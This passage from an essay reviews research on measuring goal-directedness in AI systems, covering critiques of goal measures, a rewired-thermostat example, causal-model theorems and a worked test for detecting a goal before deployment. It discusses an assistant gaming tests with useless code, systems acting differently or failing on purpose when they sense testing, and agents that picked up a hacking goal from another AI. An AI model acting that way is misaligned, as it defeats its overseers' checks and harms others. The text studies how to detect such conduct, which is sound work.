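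*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject, and that we should treat them as diagnostics of a trained system, not as evidence that it has a stable utility function. That seems too pessimistic about rankings that stay consistent across many questions, but its point about versions is important. Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to have whatever attitude to risk they chose, and it matched their targets closely. A developer can therefore change a measured preference with the next update, on purpose or by accident.

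### In the eye of the beholder?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score like MacDermott and colleagues' only shows how well a formal model we chose fits a system.

Some of their examples concern goals that a system can't affect. If there is no cheese, or a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every policy does equally well, so even a mouse wandering at random is acting optimally. Rajcic and Søgaard call these problems technical and fixable, and acknowledge that MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives zero in the case without cheese. Zero seems right if the score is meant to measure how much evidence there is, because watching a mouse where there is no cheese teaches us nothing about whether it likes cheese.

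They also argue that we can describe any goal more or less finely. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any piece of cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. However precisely we describe the goal, we can always add another condition. They give the example of a language model that seems to be trying to stop anyone else from getting administrator access to the computer it runs on. Safety researchers might look for such a goal, but we can keep adding conditions to it too.

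Predicting behavior doesn't require the finest possible description of a goal, though we can always find a finer one. We only have to distinguish two goals if they lead to different behavior in a situation we care about, and then we can test the difference by creating that situation. If we replace the cheese in a maze with bread and the mouse still comes, it wasn't after cheese in particular. If we never plan to put buffalo cheese in the maze, we needn't know whether the mouse would want it. The observer chooses which candidate goals and situations to consider, but once they are chosen, the mouse's behavior determines whether "it wants cheese" predicts better than chance.

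Methods that examine a system's internal activity face a similar objection. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss work by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers to recognize goal-directedness from a model's internal activity. The classifier learns from systems that somebody has already labeled as more or less goal-directed, so its results depend on the labeler's idea of what a goal is. By itself, it also can't distinguish a system that aims to win a tennis match from one that aims to win by a certain margin. The same reply applies here. If a reading of the internal activity lets us predict what the system will do in a situation new to both us and the classifier, the reading is informative, whatever we call the property it measures.

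Their argument about several agents is harder to answer. If two mice compete for the cheese, a mouse that walks away from it may be bluffing, and what each mouse does depends on what it expects the other to do. Measures designed for one agent in a fixed environment don't cover this, and the calculations that do cover it grow exponentially. A forecaster can use cruder predictions, but she still has to test the agents together. Levine says that in the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of AI agents picked up their goal, hacking the site, from another AI agent and not from any human. Testing one of them alone might not have revealed that it would adopt such a goal.

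### The rewired thermostat

Replacing the cheese with bread can teach us something about a mouse's goals that watching it eat cheese a thousand times would not. Levine gives the example of a thermostat. While its output is connected to a heater, we can predict it well by supposing that it wants the room to be at 20°C. If we connect the output to an air conditioner instead and the room falls to 19°C, the thermostat switches on, which makes the room colder, so it stays on. Something that wanted 20°C and knew about the rewiring would have switched off. The rule "switch on below 20" predicts the thermostat correctly with either machine attached.

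Before the rewiring, the rule and the goal gave the same predictions at every temperature, so we could not have told them apart with any amount of data from the original room. To keep the room at 20°C whichever machine we attached, a system would have to respond to the effects of its output. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt formalized this idea in a 2024 theorem, which Levine explains. They proved that if a system makes good decisions when experimenters change how its environment works, for instance by fixing a variable or hiding some of the system's observations, we can work out a causal model of the environment from those decisions alone.

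Suppose a medical program chooses between two drugs and gets a score of 1 for each patient it cures. Drug B cures half of all patients. Drug A works only for patients with a certain gene. We control what share of patients have the gene, and tell the program what it is. If the program switches from B to A when the share reaches 62.5 percent, the two drugs must be equally good in its estimation at that point. If *a* is the chance that A cures someone with the gene, then

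0.625 × *a* = 0.5,

so the program is acting as if *a* is 0.8. By repeating this for other changes, we can recover the rest of the model.

If the program always makes the best choice, the theorem lets us recover the causal structure and the probabilities exactly, except in rare coincidences. If its choices fall slightly short of the best, the errors in the recovered model are small. In 2025, Richens, Everitt and David Abel proved a companion result for agents that pursue goals with several steps. An agent that can achieve a wide enough range of such goals must have a predictive model of its environment, in the sense that we can calculate the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's policy.

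As a rough illustration, suppose a robot has a lever that works 30 percent of the time. We tell the robot to pull the lever 100 times, and to say beforehand whether it will succeed more than a certain number of times. If it understands the lever, its answer will change from yes to no as we raise that number past about 30. A robot that isn't very good at this might change its answer anywhere the two answers are about equally likely to be right, which is within roughly 5 percentage points of 30 percent. With 400 pulls, that margin shrinks to about 2 points. The error in the theorem also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for goals with n steps, even for agents that usually fail.

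These results make it much harder to explain a system's behavior by attributing strange beliefs to it. A rat that thinks the lamps are reversed will find the food only in mazes where they are reversed, so a rat that does well with both kinds of lamps, when it can tell which it is facing, must be keeping track of how they work. But the theorems assume that we know what the system is trying to do. Suppose the medical program also counts drug A's side effects as a loss of one tenth of a cure. If it still switches at 62.5 percent, then 0.625 × *a* − 0.1 = 0.5, which gives *a* = 0.96 instead of 0.8. If we didn't know that it counted side effects, we would infer 0.8 from the same switch and get the wrong model, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would lead us to expect.

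The 2024 theorem also assumes that the program's decision affects only its score, not the variables the score depends on, so the program never has to reason about a chain of consequences. Experimenters have to tell the program what they have changed. The thermostat should get the same information, since a person who didn't know about the rewiring would also turn the dial the wrong way. Levine adds that the theorem doesn't show how, or whether, the program represents the model internally. The theorem also assumes unlimited, exact access to the policy, and Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments we would need if we could only watch individual actions.

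The assumption about goals partly holds for language models, because we usually write the goal in the prompt. But Everitt and colleagues suspected that their models were also following habits from training, and the model in Arghal and colleagues' grids took detours to reach useless keys. Both are like the side effects of drug A.

### Testing a goal before deployment

The same reasoning can be used before an AI system's release to predict what it will do afterward. Suppose a developer suspects that a programming assistant aims to pass tests rather than write code that works. On ordinary tasks, the two goals usually lead to the same code. So she prepares 20 tasks that each include one wrong test, which the assistant can pass only by adding code that does nothing useful.

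Before running anything, she writes down two predictions. If the assistant pursues passing tests, she expects it to add the useless code in 90 percent of the tasks. The rival prediction assumes no goal, only that the assistant will go on doing what it did before. In earlier tasks it added code like this 30 percent of the time, so the rival says 30 percent. Suppose it does so in 16 of the 20 tasks. The logarithm of the probability of these results is

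16 × log 0.9 + 4 × log 0.1 = −10.9

for the goal, and

16 × log 0.3 + 4 × log 0.7 = −20.7

for the rival. The results are about 18,000 times more probable if it pursues passing tests. Had it added the useless code in only 10 of the tasks, the rival would have won by nearly 5,000 to 1.

A goal-based explanation should be compared with rival explanations that predict behavior well. MacDermott and colleagues use random choice as their baseline, which is easy to beat. A simple rule is a stronger rival because, as with the thermostat, it can match a goal's predictions perfectly until something changes. For a language model, the rivals might include a preference for whichever option comes first, a tendency to go for anything that looks like a key, or a copy of what the previous version did. The tests should also introduce changes that the developer expects after release, such as new tools, longer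 tasks or interaction with other agents, since success in one kind of new situation is only weak evidence of success in another.

The system may also notice that it is being tested. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with goals its makers didn't intend could behave well, or deliberately fail a test, because doing so serves those goals. The developer can add the candidate "it adds useless code only when nobody seems to be checking" and vary the prompt's hints about how closely someone will read the code. If the assistant's behavior changes with those hints, she has learned something that testing under one set of conditions would have missed. If it doesn't, the assistant may still be responding to signs she didn't think to vary.
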